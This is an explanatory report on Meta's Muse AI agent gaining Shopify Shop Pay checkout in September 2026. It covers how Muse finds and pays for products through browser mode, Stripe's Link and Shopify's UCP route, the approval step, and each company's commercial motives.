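# Meta's Muse assistant and Shopify checkout: the September 2026 deal and the dispute over AI shopping agents

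## What Meta and Shopify announced

On September 21, 2026, Shopify and Meta announced a partnership that would let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, pay for goods at Shopify stores. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person, such as finding and buying a product. Millions of businesses run their shops on Shopify's software, and the payments would go through Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, wrote on X that the partnership was "to enable agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in his own post that it would make finding products and checking out easier in Muse, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* (2026). Amazon blocked Muse from its store at around the same time.

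Almost two weeks earlier, on September 8, the day Muse launched, Shopify had added Meta to the AI services through which its merchants can sell, and it enrolled eligible merchants by default. This first step gave Muse access to the merchants' product listings. The second step concerned payment, about which the two companies had already contradicted each other.

### Muse

Muse opened to the public in the United States first. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can send an email, book travel, fill out web forms and negotiate on its user's behalf. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before a purchase. An AI model called Muse Spark powers the agent.

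Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a separate computer in Meta's cloud with its own web browser. The agent can use this browser to fill in a store's checkout form much as a person would. This way of buying, called browser mode, requires no prior arrangement with the store, although a store can try to keep the agent out, as Amazon did.

People can message Muse in its iPhone and Android app, on muse.ai or in WhatsApp. Meta promised to add support for its AI glasses later. Most use is free, but heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of people and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of the rest. Muse has no ads, but Wang said Meta was exploring commerce as another source of revenue.

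Launches in other countries followed, including the United Kingdom in November. These may not have offered the same payment options, because the September payment arrangements applied to shoppers in the United States.

### Shopify and its tools for AI shopping

Merchants sold $119.1 billion of goods through Shopify in the third quarter of 2026, including shipping and taxes, 29% more than a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (2026). Shopify's own revenue for the quarter was $3.7 billion. The company says on its *Agentic Storefronts* page that 14% of US e-commerce runs through its checkout.

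Shop Pay stores a shopper's card and address so they can pay at many stores without retyping the details. It handled $35 billion of sales in the first quarter of 2026, up 59% from a year earlier, according to Digital Transactions (2026). Shopify has also begun to offer it to websites that do not run on its platform.

Agentic commerce is the trade's name for buying and selling in which an AI agent does some or all of the shopper's part. Shopify had built much of what it needed for this before Muse appeared, and three pieces of it recur throughout the dispute:

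- Shopify Catalog is a structured database of merchants' products that AI agents can search. An entry gives a product's title, description, options, images, price and availability.
- Agentic Storefronts is the part of a merchant's Shopify settings that controls selling through AI assistants. It got its own page in the merchant's control panel on May 11, 2026. Products were by then automatically accessible to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, as Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026) records.
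- The Universal Commerce Protocol, or UCP, is an open standard from Google and Shopify by which agents and stores exchange product, cart and payment data.

Walmart, Target, Etsy, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe are among the companies that support UCP, according to The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms*. Before the September partnership, Shopify had indicated that UCP would power checkout in some Meta services and allow one-tap purchases. Neither Meta's launch post nor Lütke's sentence about the partnership mentions UCP, so they don't establish whether Muse's Shop Pay checkout uses it.

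### The launch on September 8

Shopify's September 8 update made Meta a channel in Agentic Storefronts, as ChatGPT and Copilot already were. Purva (2026) explained in *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* that when someone asks Muse to shop, it searches Shopify Catalog for matching products. The shopper may then buy on the merchant's website or use direct checkout to complete the purchase inside the AI assistant.

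Under default enrolment, Shopify connects a merchant to a sales channel unless the merchant switches it off. Shopify shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day through a single default setting, as Manic noted in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (2026).

Direct checkout was more limited than product sharing. According to Purva's summary of Shopify's documentation, it was available only to customers in the United States, and merchants had to sell there and meet Shopify's eligibility requirements. Subscriptions, bundles, customizable products and goods sold only to businesses did not qualify. A shopper might therefore find a product through Muse but have to leave the assistant to buy it.

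Shopify and Meta differed on whether shoppers could already use Shop Pay in Muse. Shopify's launch post described buying in the Muse app with Shop Pay as already possible. Purva read the post that way, as did RetailBoss in *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta's Muse AI Agent*. Meta's post of the same day listed Shop Pay as "coming soon as another way to pay", and listed support for the password manager 1Password as coming soon too.

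Meta offered Link, a payment wallet from the financial technology company Stripe, from the first day. US consumers could connect their Link accounts to Muse. Stripe announced that more than a million businesses accept Link, and that Muse could pay them with any method the shopper had saved in Link. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the purchase the shopper has approved. Based on that description, Muse could in principle already buy from a Shopify store that takes ordinary cards. Shop Pay would add a second way to pay, owned by Shopify.

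Purva noticed the conflict between the two posts the day after they appeared but did not resolve it. Meta's version is probably more reliable, because Meta decides which payment methods its app offers. Shopify was writing for merchants, and it may have called the feature available because the merchants' side of the connection was ready. The two posts would then be compatible, though a merchant who read only Shopify's would have misunderstood what shoppers could do that day. Another possibility is that some users got Shop Pay before others, though neither post mentions a staged release of it.

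### What the September 21 partnership added

The new element of the deal was the promise about payment, particularly Lütke's phrase "all Shopify stores". Hutchinson wrote that the deal would allow Muse to search Shopify, find relevant products and negotiate prices, but little of this was new. Muse could search the Catalog from its first day under the arrangement of September 8, and Meta had listed negotiation among the agent's general abilities at launch.

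Taken literally, that phrase covers much more than the direct checkout of September 8, which excluded several kinds of product and stores that do not sell to the United States. Shopify may have meant to drop those restrictions, or Lütke may have been speaking loosely while they remained in place. Or "agentic checkout" may be a broader term that includes purchases Muse makes on a store's own website with Shop Pay. That would explain how Muse could still buy from a store outside the direct checkout program, but Lütke's sentence is too short to confirm it.

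Because of the contradiction at launch, the September 21 news can be read in two ways. If Shop Pay already worked in Muse for eligible stores on September 8, the news was that it would extend to the remaining stores. Otherwise, Shop Pay was still "coming soon," as Meta had described it, and the news was that both chief executives had publicly committed to it. The second reading better fits Meta's launch post and the later coverage, most of which treated Shop Pay in Muse as new.

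### Whether Shop Pay works in Muse yet

It remains unclear whether shoppers can now use Shop Pay in Muse, and press reports after September 21 disagree. The day after the announcement, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported that neither company had said when the checkout would be available to all Muse users. A day later, *Shopify shares jump 8% as Meta's Muse AI agent adds Shop Pay* (Holloway, 2026) treated Muse as already having access. As of October 1, Muse would "soon" be able to complete purchases at Shopify stores, according to *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026).

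None of these is strong evidence. Holloway was writing about a rise in Shopify's share price, and financial headlines often use the present tense for a deal on the day the companies announce it. Kitson's article credits another trade publication, Emerce, and may only restate the announcement from ten days earlier, though it does suggest that no widely reported launch had happened since. Albu's point is the most useful because it concerns what the companies left out, and a company with a finished feature would usually announce that people can use it.

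The companies' latest dated statements specifically about Shop Pay in Muse are the two posts of September 21. Lütke wrote that the partnership was "to enable" the checkout, while Zuckerberg, as Hutchinson relays it, described what the partnership will do. When Shopify published its quarterly results on November 3, its president, Harley Finkelstein, spoke of building commerce into "every surface, every agent", which is too general to confirm anything about Muse.

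Merchants' figures may not settle the question either. Shopify attributes orders from the channel to Meta, and merchants can see them in the control panel. But Purva explained that the sales total in Shopify's reports combines direct checkout with purchases by shoppers the assistant sent to the merchant's website. A store could therefore record sales from Meta even if no shopper paid with Shop Pay inside Muse.

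Muse has had access to eligible merchants' products since September 8, regardless of the status of the payment feature. The direct checkout that Shopify documented that month was only for customers in the United States, and Stripe likewise offered Link in Muse to US consumers. Someone who started using Muse in the United Kingdom in November could use either service only if it had since been extended there, which none of the September announcements promised.

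### Which terms are public

For a sale through Meta's direct checkout, a merchant pays the standard payment-processing fees and no additional selling fee to Shopify. These terms between Shopify and its merchants don't establish whether Shopify gives Meta a share of what it earns on the order, or whether Meta pays for access to the Catalog. Albu found no disclosure of financial terms from either company, and Holloway also called the structure of the deal undisclosed. Wang's remark to Axios about commerce revenue shows that Meta was interested in earning money this way, but not that the Shopify deal already pays Meta anything.

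Neither company announced an exclusive arrangement, and their other dealings suggest there isn't one. Muse launched with Stripe's wallet and was to keep it, since Meta introduced Shop Pay as "another" way to pay. Shopify lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft alongside Meta as channels for its merchants. A narrower form of exclusivity is still possible, such as Meta promising to favor Shop Pay at Shopify stores, but there is no public sign of it.

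Meta gets the contents of Shopify's Catalog, including prices and availability. Orders go to the merchant's control panel as they would from any other channel. Less is public about what Meta learns from a completed order and how long it keeps the record. Meta has promised that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data on that person's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. Meta may train its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. These terms cover Muse in general, and Meta's launch post contains no separate rule for purchase records from Shopify's checkout.

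The terms for shoppers are also incomplete. Kitson wrote that Muse would complete purchases "independently", but Meta's stated policy is that Muse checks with the shopper before buying anything, and no announcement about Shop Pay changed that. Purchases through Link come with protections that Meta announced at launch, including free cover for lost or damaged items and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Meta did not promise the same for Shop Pay in its launch post, so shoppers who switched from Link to Shop Pay could not assume they had the same cover.

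## How Muse completes a purchase

A shopper might type "running shoes, size 9, under $90" into Muse. Muse searches for shoes, the shopper picks a pair, Muse asks for permission to pay, and a store ships the order. Muse has two ways to find products and three ways to pay for them, and which ones it uses depends on the store.

The fullest public account of these routes comes from Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's client code, the part of the software that runs on the user's device. He posted his findings on LinkedIn about three hours after Meta announced the agent, and PPC Land, an online advertising trade site, reported them. The code is good evidence of what Meta had built but weaker evidence of what shoppers could use that day, since companies often ship a feature inside an app before they switch it on.

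### Finding the shoes

Muse can search the open web by visiting stores in its browser and reading their pages. Kaziukėnas judged this method usable almost anywhere but slow and fragile. For example, a store might show a good price for a shoe and reveal only after a click that size 9 has sold out.

Muse can also query Shopify Catalog, whose structured entries let software filter for size 9 and a price below $90 without interpreting a web page. The Catalog contains only what merchants have listed there, so Kaziukėnas went too far in calling it universal as well as exact. The Paypers reported that Shopify offers an "Agentic plan" to brands whose shops run on other software, so the Catalog does extend beyond Shopify's own stores.

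Shopify lets developers who work with its product data replace its ranking with their own. Meta didn't explain in its launch post how Muse ranks products, including why it would show a shopper those three pairs of shoes first.

Once the shopper chooses a pair, the payment route depends on what the store's systems support. According to Kaziukėnas, Muse switches to a more structured form of automation where it can. The shopper can also decline the automated options and finish the purchase on the merchant's website.

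### When Muse has to ask

Muse needs no approval for ordinary browsing, such as opening stores and comparing shoes. According to Meta (2026), it checks with the user before "sensitive actions", such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program, Sentinel, enforces this from the same virtual machine. Axios reported that Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. The safeguard therefore doesn't rely on Muse to request approval. Users can also restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

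The request to buy appears as a card with two choices, Allow and Deny. Kaziukėnas found this step in all three payment routes. Meta's designers considered such cards essential because they thought some decisions needed more than conversation. A shopper who writes "those look good" may not mean "buy them", but a tap on Allow is hard to misread.

Muse asks for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. Meta's designers said this was to avoid "banner blindness", in which people who see too many notices stop reading them. If Muse asked at every step, users would learn to approve everything. Meta's executives gave Axios much the same explanation.

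Some evidence for this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Its users approved 93% of its permission requests, according to Techlicious, a consumer technology site, and Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue". Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't show how many users had stopped reading them. Still, a shopper who had to approve every page Muse opened would rarely have a reason to refuse, and might then read the payment request less carefully.

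That last request matters even for a pair of shoes. "Under $90" could mean the price before or after shipping and tax, and an $84 pair might come to $97 with both included. With Stripe's Link wallet, the shopper approves the total, so they have a chance to notice the difference. A wrong size is easier to miss because it usually doesn't change the total.

### Paying in browser mode

In browser mode, Muse fills in the store's ordinary checkout form with the shopper's name, delivery address, email address and card details. The merchant's payment system receives a card number, but Meta says Muse can't see the shopper's payment methods. The virtual machine keeps them in secure storage, and Muse can use them without reading them.

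Merchants can't tell a buying agent from a scraper, a program that copies a site's contents, unless the agent identifies itself. Brent W Peterson, who writes about agentic commerce, commented under Kaziukėnas's post that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years."

Kaziukėnas expected most website operators to block agents that browse their sites. He thought the lasting solution would be interfaces that stores build for agents, which is roughly what the Shopify route offers.

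### Paying with Link

Kaziukėnas identified direct payment with Link as a separate route for sites that already use Stripe. At other stores, Muse can presumably use browser mode to enter Link's single-use card into an ordinary checkout form, so the Link and browser routes overlap.

Link describes the card's use on its help page for AI agents in general. For the shoes, it would go roughly as follows:

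1. Muse puts the shoes in the cart, goes to checkout and sends Link a "spend request" with a maximum amount, say $100.
2. The shopper approves the request with a passkey, a fingerprint or a face scan. Link doesn't accept a password, because it wants to be sure that a human is approving.
3. Link places a hold for $100 on the shopper's chosen payment method and gives Muse a one-time card.
4. Muse completes the checkout, and the store charges the final price of $97.

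According to Stripe's announcement, the shopper approves the purchase in the Muse chat. The shopper probably taps Allow there and then confirms with a passkey or scan, but the announcement doesn't mention those steps. Neither Muse nor the store receives the shopper's real card number. The one-time number would be of little use to anyone who later stole it from the store.

Stripe calls the card "scoped to the approved purchase". This limits how much a mistake can cost, but it doesn't ensure that the agent buys the shoes the shopper chose. According to Link's help page on agent purchases, the approval covers only the proposed amount, and the shopper is responsible for the purchase even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. The page also says that Link had no access to order details as of June 2026, so it could not have checked the size or model.

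A purchase through Link can also fail before payment. Some stores use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, or other bot detection that stops the agent at checkout. Link sets a daily spending limit that the shopper can't raise, and some cards that it accepts elsewhere don't work for agent purchases. If the shopper doesn't answer a request in time, it expires and the shopper pays nothing. Link's page gives the deadline as 30 minutes in one answer and 10 minutes in another.

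### Paying by the Shopify route

At a Shopify store, Muse may be able to exchange structured data with the store's systems instead of filling out the form. Kaziukėnas thought this was "most likely" Shop Pay running over the UCP standard.

He was probably right. Shopify had earlier hinted at UCP in Meta services, Meta joined the standard's technical council in April 2026, and Shopify's developer documents include a way to pay with Shop Pay through UCP. But the hint came before Muse launched and didn't name it. The route was in the launch-day code, but Meta may not have activated it yet, so its presence doesn't show whether Shop Pay was ready.

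Shopify divides a UCP purchase into discovery, cart, checkout and orders, with the payment credential entering at checkout. If Muse buys the shoes this way, the sequence would be:

1. **Discovery.** Muse finds the shoes in the Catalog and reads the store's UCP profile, a file at a standard location on the store's website. The profile gives the store's UCP version, its capabilities and the place to send checkout requests, as Shopify explains in a tutorial.
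2. **Cart.** Muse adds the right model and size. Shopify also has a waiting list for a "universal cart" that could hold items from several merchants, including some that don't use its platform.
3. **Checkout.** Muse opens a checkout session and supplies details such as the buyer's email address. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* documentation includes commands to update, complete or cancel the session. It also includes a setting that opens a web link on "escalation", presumably when the buyer has to take over.
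4. **Payment credential.** Meta's system obtains a Shop Token, a piece of data that authorizes payment from the shopper's Shop Pay wallet, and passes it to the store.
5. **Order.** The store processes the payment and creates the order. The company that runs the agent has to match its own records to the store's if it wants to tell the shopper what happened.

Shopify's *Shop Pay handler* documentation describes two ways to obtain the token. A company can embed Shop Pay in its own checkout, where the buyer confirms each payment in the wallet. Or the buyer can link a Shop Pay account once, which gives the company limited access to the wallet for later purchases. The second method would suit an agent that works in a chat, but Meta hasn't disclosed which Muse uses.

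The token is meant to keep the card number away from the agent. Descope, a company that sells login software, describes this as a design goal of UCP, in which credentials travel as tokens from the wallet, through the agent's platform, to the merchant. If a store doesn't accept Shop Pay, the wallet can still generate a different credential that the store's own payment processor can handle. This may be part of what Tobi Lütke meant when he promised checkout on "all Shopify stores".

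Structured data spares the agent from reading a web form, but a store may need information that the agent cannot supply. One thread on Shopify's developer forum in early November was about how an agent could collect a required field such as a delivery date, which an order for ordinary running shoes would not need. Another developer followed the official demonstration but could not create a checkout because the request lacked the buyer's IP address.

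### Whose permission the Shopify route needs

Manil Uppal, who works on software for shopping agents, described access to UCP on Shopify as a "double opt-in" in a comment under Kaziukėnas's post. Uppal said an agent needs approval from Shopify and then from each merchant's own system. That would limit access mostly to the largest companies, because few others could persuade thousands of merchants one by one.

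Shopify's documentation supports the first half of this. An agent may complete a checkout itself only with Shopify's permission; otherwise, the buyer must pay on the merchant's checkout page. That permission appears to be difficult to get. In the forum thread *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, one developer said they had found no public way to apply for it. In October, several others asked on the forum for access to Shop Pay payments, and developers in two threads reported "access denied" errors when trying to connect to shoppers' wallets.

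The second half doesn't fit Muse well, because Shopify enrols merchants by default and lets them opt out. Meta therefore did not need each merchant's approval before its agent could search their products. Purva notes that merchants can choose whether customers buy directly on Meta or go to the online store.

Uppal may have meant a different kind of developer, one who connects to stores through UCP without being an official channel in Agentic Storefronts and who might need something from each merchant. But Shopify's published condition for completing a checkout is its own permission, which makes Shopify the main gatekeeper.

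### Confirmation and receipt

After payment, the shopper can check the order in several places. Muse keeps a log of what it has done and what it plans to do. Link lists the transaction in its app, and the charge may appear on the shopper's bank statement as "LINK*" followed by the merchant's name. The merchant also has the order. For a sale through Agentic Storefronts, the transaction goes through the merchant's Shopify store. Under Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, the merchant remains the "seller of record", the business legally responsible for the sale.

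Of these records, only the merchant's establishes whether the shoes are on their way. Link warns that an approved request doesn't guarantee that the merchant received a payment or created an order. A pending charge doesn't prove either one, because the hold can appear before the store has taken any money. The merchant has up to seven days to collect the payment before the hold expires. To avoid paying twice, Link advises shoppers to look for an order before they approve a second request for the same item.

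The shopper may also not receive the confirmation email. Link notes that an agent might have given the store a different email address from the one in the shopper's Link account.

### Returning the shoes

If a shopper buys shoes that are the right size but pinch, the merchant's normal return policy applies, including its deadline, any restocking fee and the cost of return shipping. If the store refunds the one-time card, Link has to pass the money back to the shopper's original payment method. Link recommends keeping the merchant's refund confirmation in case the money doesn't arrive.

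A mistake by Muse is harder to resolve. If Muse orders the wrong size, Link directs the shopper to Meta, the company behind the agent, or to the merchant for a return. Under refund rules published before Muse launched, Link would not review requests for refunds on the grounds that an agent had chosen the wrong product. It would consider requests over duplicate charges, unauthorized charges and payments made without the shopper's biometric approval. Shoppers had 120 days to ask, and Link would refund at most $500 per transaction.

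Muse purchases through Link can also come with insurance. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* gives these limits for each claim:

| Protection | Limit per claim |
|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 |
| No-fee returns | $250 |
| Price protection | $500 |
| Refund guarantee | $1,000 |

Link also offers the first three on some of its other purchases, and adds the refund guarantee for Muse. When PPC Land checked in September, the page gave the same four numbers in pounds, although Muse was available only in the United States, and carried a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region. Link's website had probably served a British version to a reader outside the United States. By November 2026 the page gave the limits in dollars.

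The page also says the protections apply "wherever Muse is available", which conflicts with the legal terms. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), in effect since September 8, limits eligibility to US residents and the special coverage for Muse to purchases made in the United States. The legal terms are the safer guide. Link's wallet for agents was also open only to people who had created their accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore, so a British user with a British Link account could not have used the wallet or received its protections.

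The no-fee returns cover might pay for a US shopper to send back shoes that don't fit. According to Link's *When does my protection start and end?*, this cover, the price protection and the cover for damage, loss and theft all last for 90 days from purchase or delivery, whichever comes first. The refund guarantee might help if Muse ordered the wrong size. Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* lists damaged goods, used goods, custom orders and shipping charges among the exclusions, but not an agent's mistake. Link says further exclusions apply, so the shopper can't count on a payout.

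An insurance agency, Cover Genius, handles these claims, and a subsidiary of the insurer AIG covers physical goods. Stripe doesn't pay claims itself, accepts no obligation to pay if the insurer refuses, and may end the program at any time. A shopper who deletes a Link account loses the right to make new claims on earlier purchases.

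## Why Shopify and Meta want agents at the checkout

Shopify and Meta have different reasons for wanting AI agents to buy from online stores. Shopify wants its merchants' products to appear wherever people shop, including in assistants that other companies run. Meta already shows people products on Facebook and Instagram, and Muse lets it help with the purchase too. Amazon took the opposite view and blocked Muse.

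### Selling wherever people shop

Shopify launched Agentic Storefronts with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in December 2025, nine months before the Muse deal. Tobi Lütke said the company was making every Shopify store "agent-ready by default", according to BetaKit's *Shopify merchants can now sell products through AI chatbots*. Vanessa Lee, a vice-president of product, said that new shopping experiences were appearing every few weeks and that the company would "make sure Shopify merchants are there and show up strong".

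This argument is strongest for small businesses. A candle maker with two employees can't negotiate with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, or build a connection to each. Shopify can do that work once for all its merchants. It tells merchants that AI platforms can use the product data already in their stores, without a separate product feed for each channel. Shopify adds eligible products to the Catalog automatically.

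Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, said on the company's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 that AI search was especially helpful to smaller brands, Digital Commerce 360 reported. He argued that a search engine ranks products by popularity against a few keywords, while an agent can query the Catalog several times and combine what it learns. He gave the example of a shopper who needs a child's car seat that fits in a sedan. A keyword search finds popular car seats, but an agent can also consider the seat's dimensions and the type of car, and may find a less popular seat that fits.

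Finkelstein supported this by saying that 75% of the orders Shopify attributed to AI that quarter came from outside its 100 largest product categories. This figure alone doesn't show that AI helps small brands. If 70% of all Shopify orders come from outside those categories, AI has changed little. Large companies can also sell many products in small categories.

It is also unclear how ready the stores were. Finkelstein said on the same call that every Shopify merchant was "UCP-ready". Yet in May 2026 Originality.ai found UCP files on only 26 of more than three million public websites it scanned, according to PPC Land. Shopify may have added the files after the scan, or the scan may have included few Shopify stores. "Ready" may also mean only that Shopify can connect a store when an agent needs it.

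### Structured data and scraping

Shopify's second argument is that agents will read stores' product pages anyway, so merchants are better off giving them good data. An assistant without access to the Catalog can scrape a store's website, but it may quote last week's price or miss a key measurement for a car seat. The merchant then loses the sale or disappoints the customer.

Finkelstein called the Catalog "the authoritative source of truth for AI product discovery". He said Shopify had spent about two years on the search index, drawing on 20 years of commerce data from more than a billion products. As his main evidence that this work was effective, he said "AI searches powered by Catalog converted twice the rate of those using scraped data", meaning they led to a purchase twice as often. He attributed the difference to Catalog products appearing complete, accurate and in the right context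 when someone is ready to buy.

The explanation is plausible, but little is known about how Shopify measured the difference. In Digital Commerce 360's account of the call, Finkelstein doesn't give either conversion rate, the number of searches, the period or the assistants involved. The rates matter because doubling from 10 purchases per 1,000 searches would add ten sales, while doubling from one would add only one.

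The two groups of searches may also have differed in other ways. Assistants that use the Catalog may offer an easier checkout, or attract people who are closer to buying. Shopify could have isolated the effect of the data by randomly sending similar requests to either the Catalog or scraped pages and comparing the purchases, but Finkelstein didn't describe such a test.

Even a perfect measurement would show only that an agent sells more with good data than with bad data. Merchants also want to know whether a store does better by admitting agents than by keeping them out, and the measurement wouldn't show that, because some of the shoppers who buy through an agent might have come to the store anyway.

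### The merchant stays the seller

Many retailers worry that an AI platform will replace them as "merchant of record", the business that formally makes the sale, and take over the customer data that comes with that role. Retail TouchPoints' *AI Shopping Update* (2026) described this concern when OpenAI moved away from checkout inside ChatGPT.

Shopify responds that its merchants remain the sellers, as its terms state. It also kept much of the store's own checkout in ChatGPT, where shoppers pay in an in-app browser that carries over the merchant's branding, pricing rules and payment methods.

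Direct checkout in Muse would preserve less of this. The merchant would still make the sale, but the shopper might never see the store, where they could have noticed a matching product or joined a mailing list. Shopify can reduce the loss by giving assistants more than a price and a photo. When it launched Agentic Storefronts, it planned to let agents draw on a merchant's policies, frequently asked questions and brand voice, and to show merchants what shoppers were asking about.

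Lee said in March that Shopify wanted agentic commerce to "scale to every product a customer might want to purchase". In September, direct checkout still fell well short of that because of the kinds of product it excluded.

Shopify's interest in shopping agents goes beyond what it earns from each order. "Shopify runs underneath it all," Finkelstein said of a future in which either people or agents do the shopping. If sales move from websites to assistants, merchants may care less about Shopify's website design tools. Shopify can stay useful by supplying the product data and checkout behind the assistant, even for brands that don't have a Shopify store.

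This also explains why Shopify mainly supports agents that go through its own systems. Finkelstein said the company builds the basic tools and lets "the best developers and the best companies in the world" build on them, but an agent still needs Shopify's permission to complete a checkout itself.

### Shopify's rule on human review

Shopify had earlier been more cautious about agents. According to PPC Land, it put warnings for agents in its merchants' robots.txt files, which set a website's rules for automated visitors, but did not try to block all agents. It also required "buy-for-me" agents to include human review. A skeptic might suspect that Shopify relaxed this rule for a partner as large as Meta.

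Muse appears to meet the requirement for human review, in the most natural meaning of the term, because a person can stop any purchase at the approval step before money moves.

The review may not be very thorough, though. Suppose Muse chooses a car seat that is too wide for the shopper's sedan. If the shopper glances at the $180 total and taps Allow, they have reviewed the purchase without catching the mistake. The store can't tell how carefully the shopper reviewed the order. In browser mode, it receives a completed form and has to trust that someone approved it.

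Meta could also loosen the approval step later. Its executives told Axios that Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has already authorized them. Each purchase currently needs a new approval, but a parent who orders the same diapers every month might prefer to approve a year of orders at once. Shopify would then have to decide whether that approval counts as human review of each order.

Shopify has more control over Meta than a warning in a text file would give it. If Muse stopped asking shoppers for approval before paying, Shopify could presumably withdraw Meta's permission to complete checkouts. Muse could still visit a store in browser mode, where the written policy would continue to matter.

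### Meta's earlier shopping features

Meta had been bringing shopping closer to its apps for months before it released Muse. In March 2026 it introduced a one-tap checkout for ads. Stripe, which processes payments for it, explained how this works on Facebook:

1. A business turns on the feature in its Stripe account and links its Meta advertising account.
2. A shopper sees the business's ad on Facebook and taps "Buy now".
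3. Meta opens a checkout inside the app and fills in the payment details saved in the shopper's Meta wallet.
4. The shopper buys the product, and the business ships it.

The sports merchandise seller Fanatics and the clothing and home goods retailer Quince were among the first businesses to use it. Nicola Mendelsohn, who runs Meta's business group, told a retail conference that Meta wanted "a world where discovery and commerce happen almost seamlessly together". Meta was also testing an AI feature that showed reviews, discounts and product recommendations to people who had clicked on an ad.

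In April, Meta added shopping features based on its Muse Spark model to the Meta AI app, a chatbot separate from Muse. Choudhary reports in *Meta introduces new shopping upgrades under AI model Muse Spark* that the chatbot could suggest outfits, help furnish a room or recommend a gift. It drew on posts from creators and brands people follow on Instagram and Facebook. Meta planned to bring the features to those apps within weeks.

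The ad checkout helps people buy a product they have already noticed, and the chatbot helps them decide what they want. Muse can do both and then make the purchase, including at stores that don't advertise on Facebook. Businesses had to switch on the Facebook checkout themselves, but Shopify connected eligible merchants to Muse by default, which some merchants came to resent.

### Why Meta relies on payment partners

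The Facebook checkout shows that Meta can store a shopper's payment details. But for an agent to shop across the internet, thousands of unrelated stores also have to accept the payment, and partners have already built those connections. Stripe says its Link wallet has more than 300 million users worldwide, many of whom have presumably saved a card. Shop Pay offers something similar and connects directly to Shopify's stores.

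Meta presented Link's one-time card as a safety feature. It may also reassure people who would hesitate to give their card number to an advertising company's AI agent. Partners can also handle refunds and insurance, which Meta would otherwise have to arrange.

Competitors can use the same services, which is a drawback for Meta. Stripe announced that Link also helps power payments for two other agents, Grok Bot and Instinct, and Shopify supplies rival assistants too. To attract more shoppers than its rivals, Muse will have to be a better agent or reach people more easily, for example through WhatsApp.

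That reach probably helped Meta find partners. Muse topped the App Store charts within days of its launch, which none of Meta's earlier AI apps had done, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). By September 23, PayPal, Ticketmaster, Stripe and Shopify were allowing Muse to access their services. PayPal had also been one of the first two payment partners for Meta's ad checkout in March.

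PayPal, the travel company Expedia and the ticket seller Fever announced their Muse deals with pictures of the agent's mascot, a round, fluffy character. In the pictures, according to Reason Why's *Meta le pone cara a Muse*, the mascot holds PayPal's logo, carries Fever's tickets and stands beside a suitcase for Expedia. The pictures suggest that Muse is meant to do things like plan a trip, but they don't show whether it can pay for a hotel room without sending the user to Expedia's website.

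These deals would take Muse beyond the physical goods that most people associate with Shopify, and may matter more than adding another store would. Meta has presented Muse as an agent that can handle a whole task, and a weekend away might involve a hotel, concert tickets and new shoes. If one company refuses to accept agents, Muse can be left unable to finish the task. The restaurant booking service Resy, for instance, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

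### What Meta gains if it keeps the data out of its ads

Meta pledged to keep Muse users' conversations and data out of its advertising systems, a surprising promise from a company that earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. Someone who asks Muse to find a car seat for under $200 reveals what they want and how much they will pay. PPC Land argued that Meta had closed off the best information about shoppers' intentions it had ever collected, and questioned whether the separation would last.

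Meta made the opposite choice for its chatbot. In October 2025, it was about to notify users that their conversations with Meta AI would influence the ads they saw. The only way to opt out was to not use Meta AI (Fortune, 2025). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, worried that the chatbot might start nudging people to reveal details that would help advertisers target them. Under these two policies, asking Meta AI about car seats could affect the ads someone saw, but asking Muse would not.

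Meta may have decided that an agent needs more trust than a chatbot. People have to let Muse read their email and use their passwords before it can do much for them, and many would refuse if they expected to see ads based on what it found. The pledge could therefore bring Meta more users.

Meta can also make money through subscriptions and, as Alexandr Wang has suggested, through commerce, which could mean taking a commission when Muse helps make a sale. PYMNTS noted that Muse costs more to run than a chatbot and that Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier, which leaves the $100 plan and commissions to cover the cost. Few companies have tested such commissions.

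Shopping could also improve the agent. If a shopper who hasn't opted out of AI training rejects a car seat and explains that it won't fit, Meta gains a useful example of a mistake its agent made.

Meta may also still learn about some purchases under the pledge, because an order creates records outside Muse. Even if Muse shares nothing with the advertising systems, a store that advertises on Facebook might report the sale to Meta to measure how well its ads work.

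For the data it does cover, the pledge depends on Meta keeping its word. Meta planned to add a stronger protection, Muse Confidential VM, later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, and Meta says this would prevent even Meta from reading the conversations or other data inside. The order and delivery address would still have to leave the machine because the store needs them.

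## Why Amazon blocked Muse

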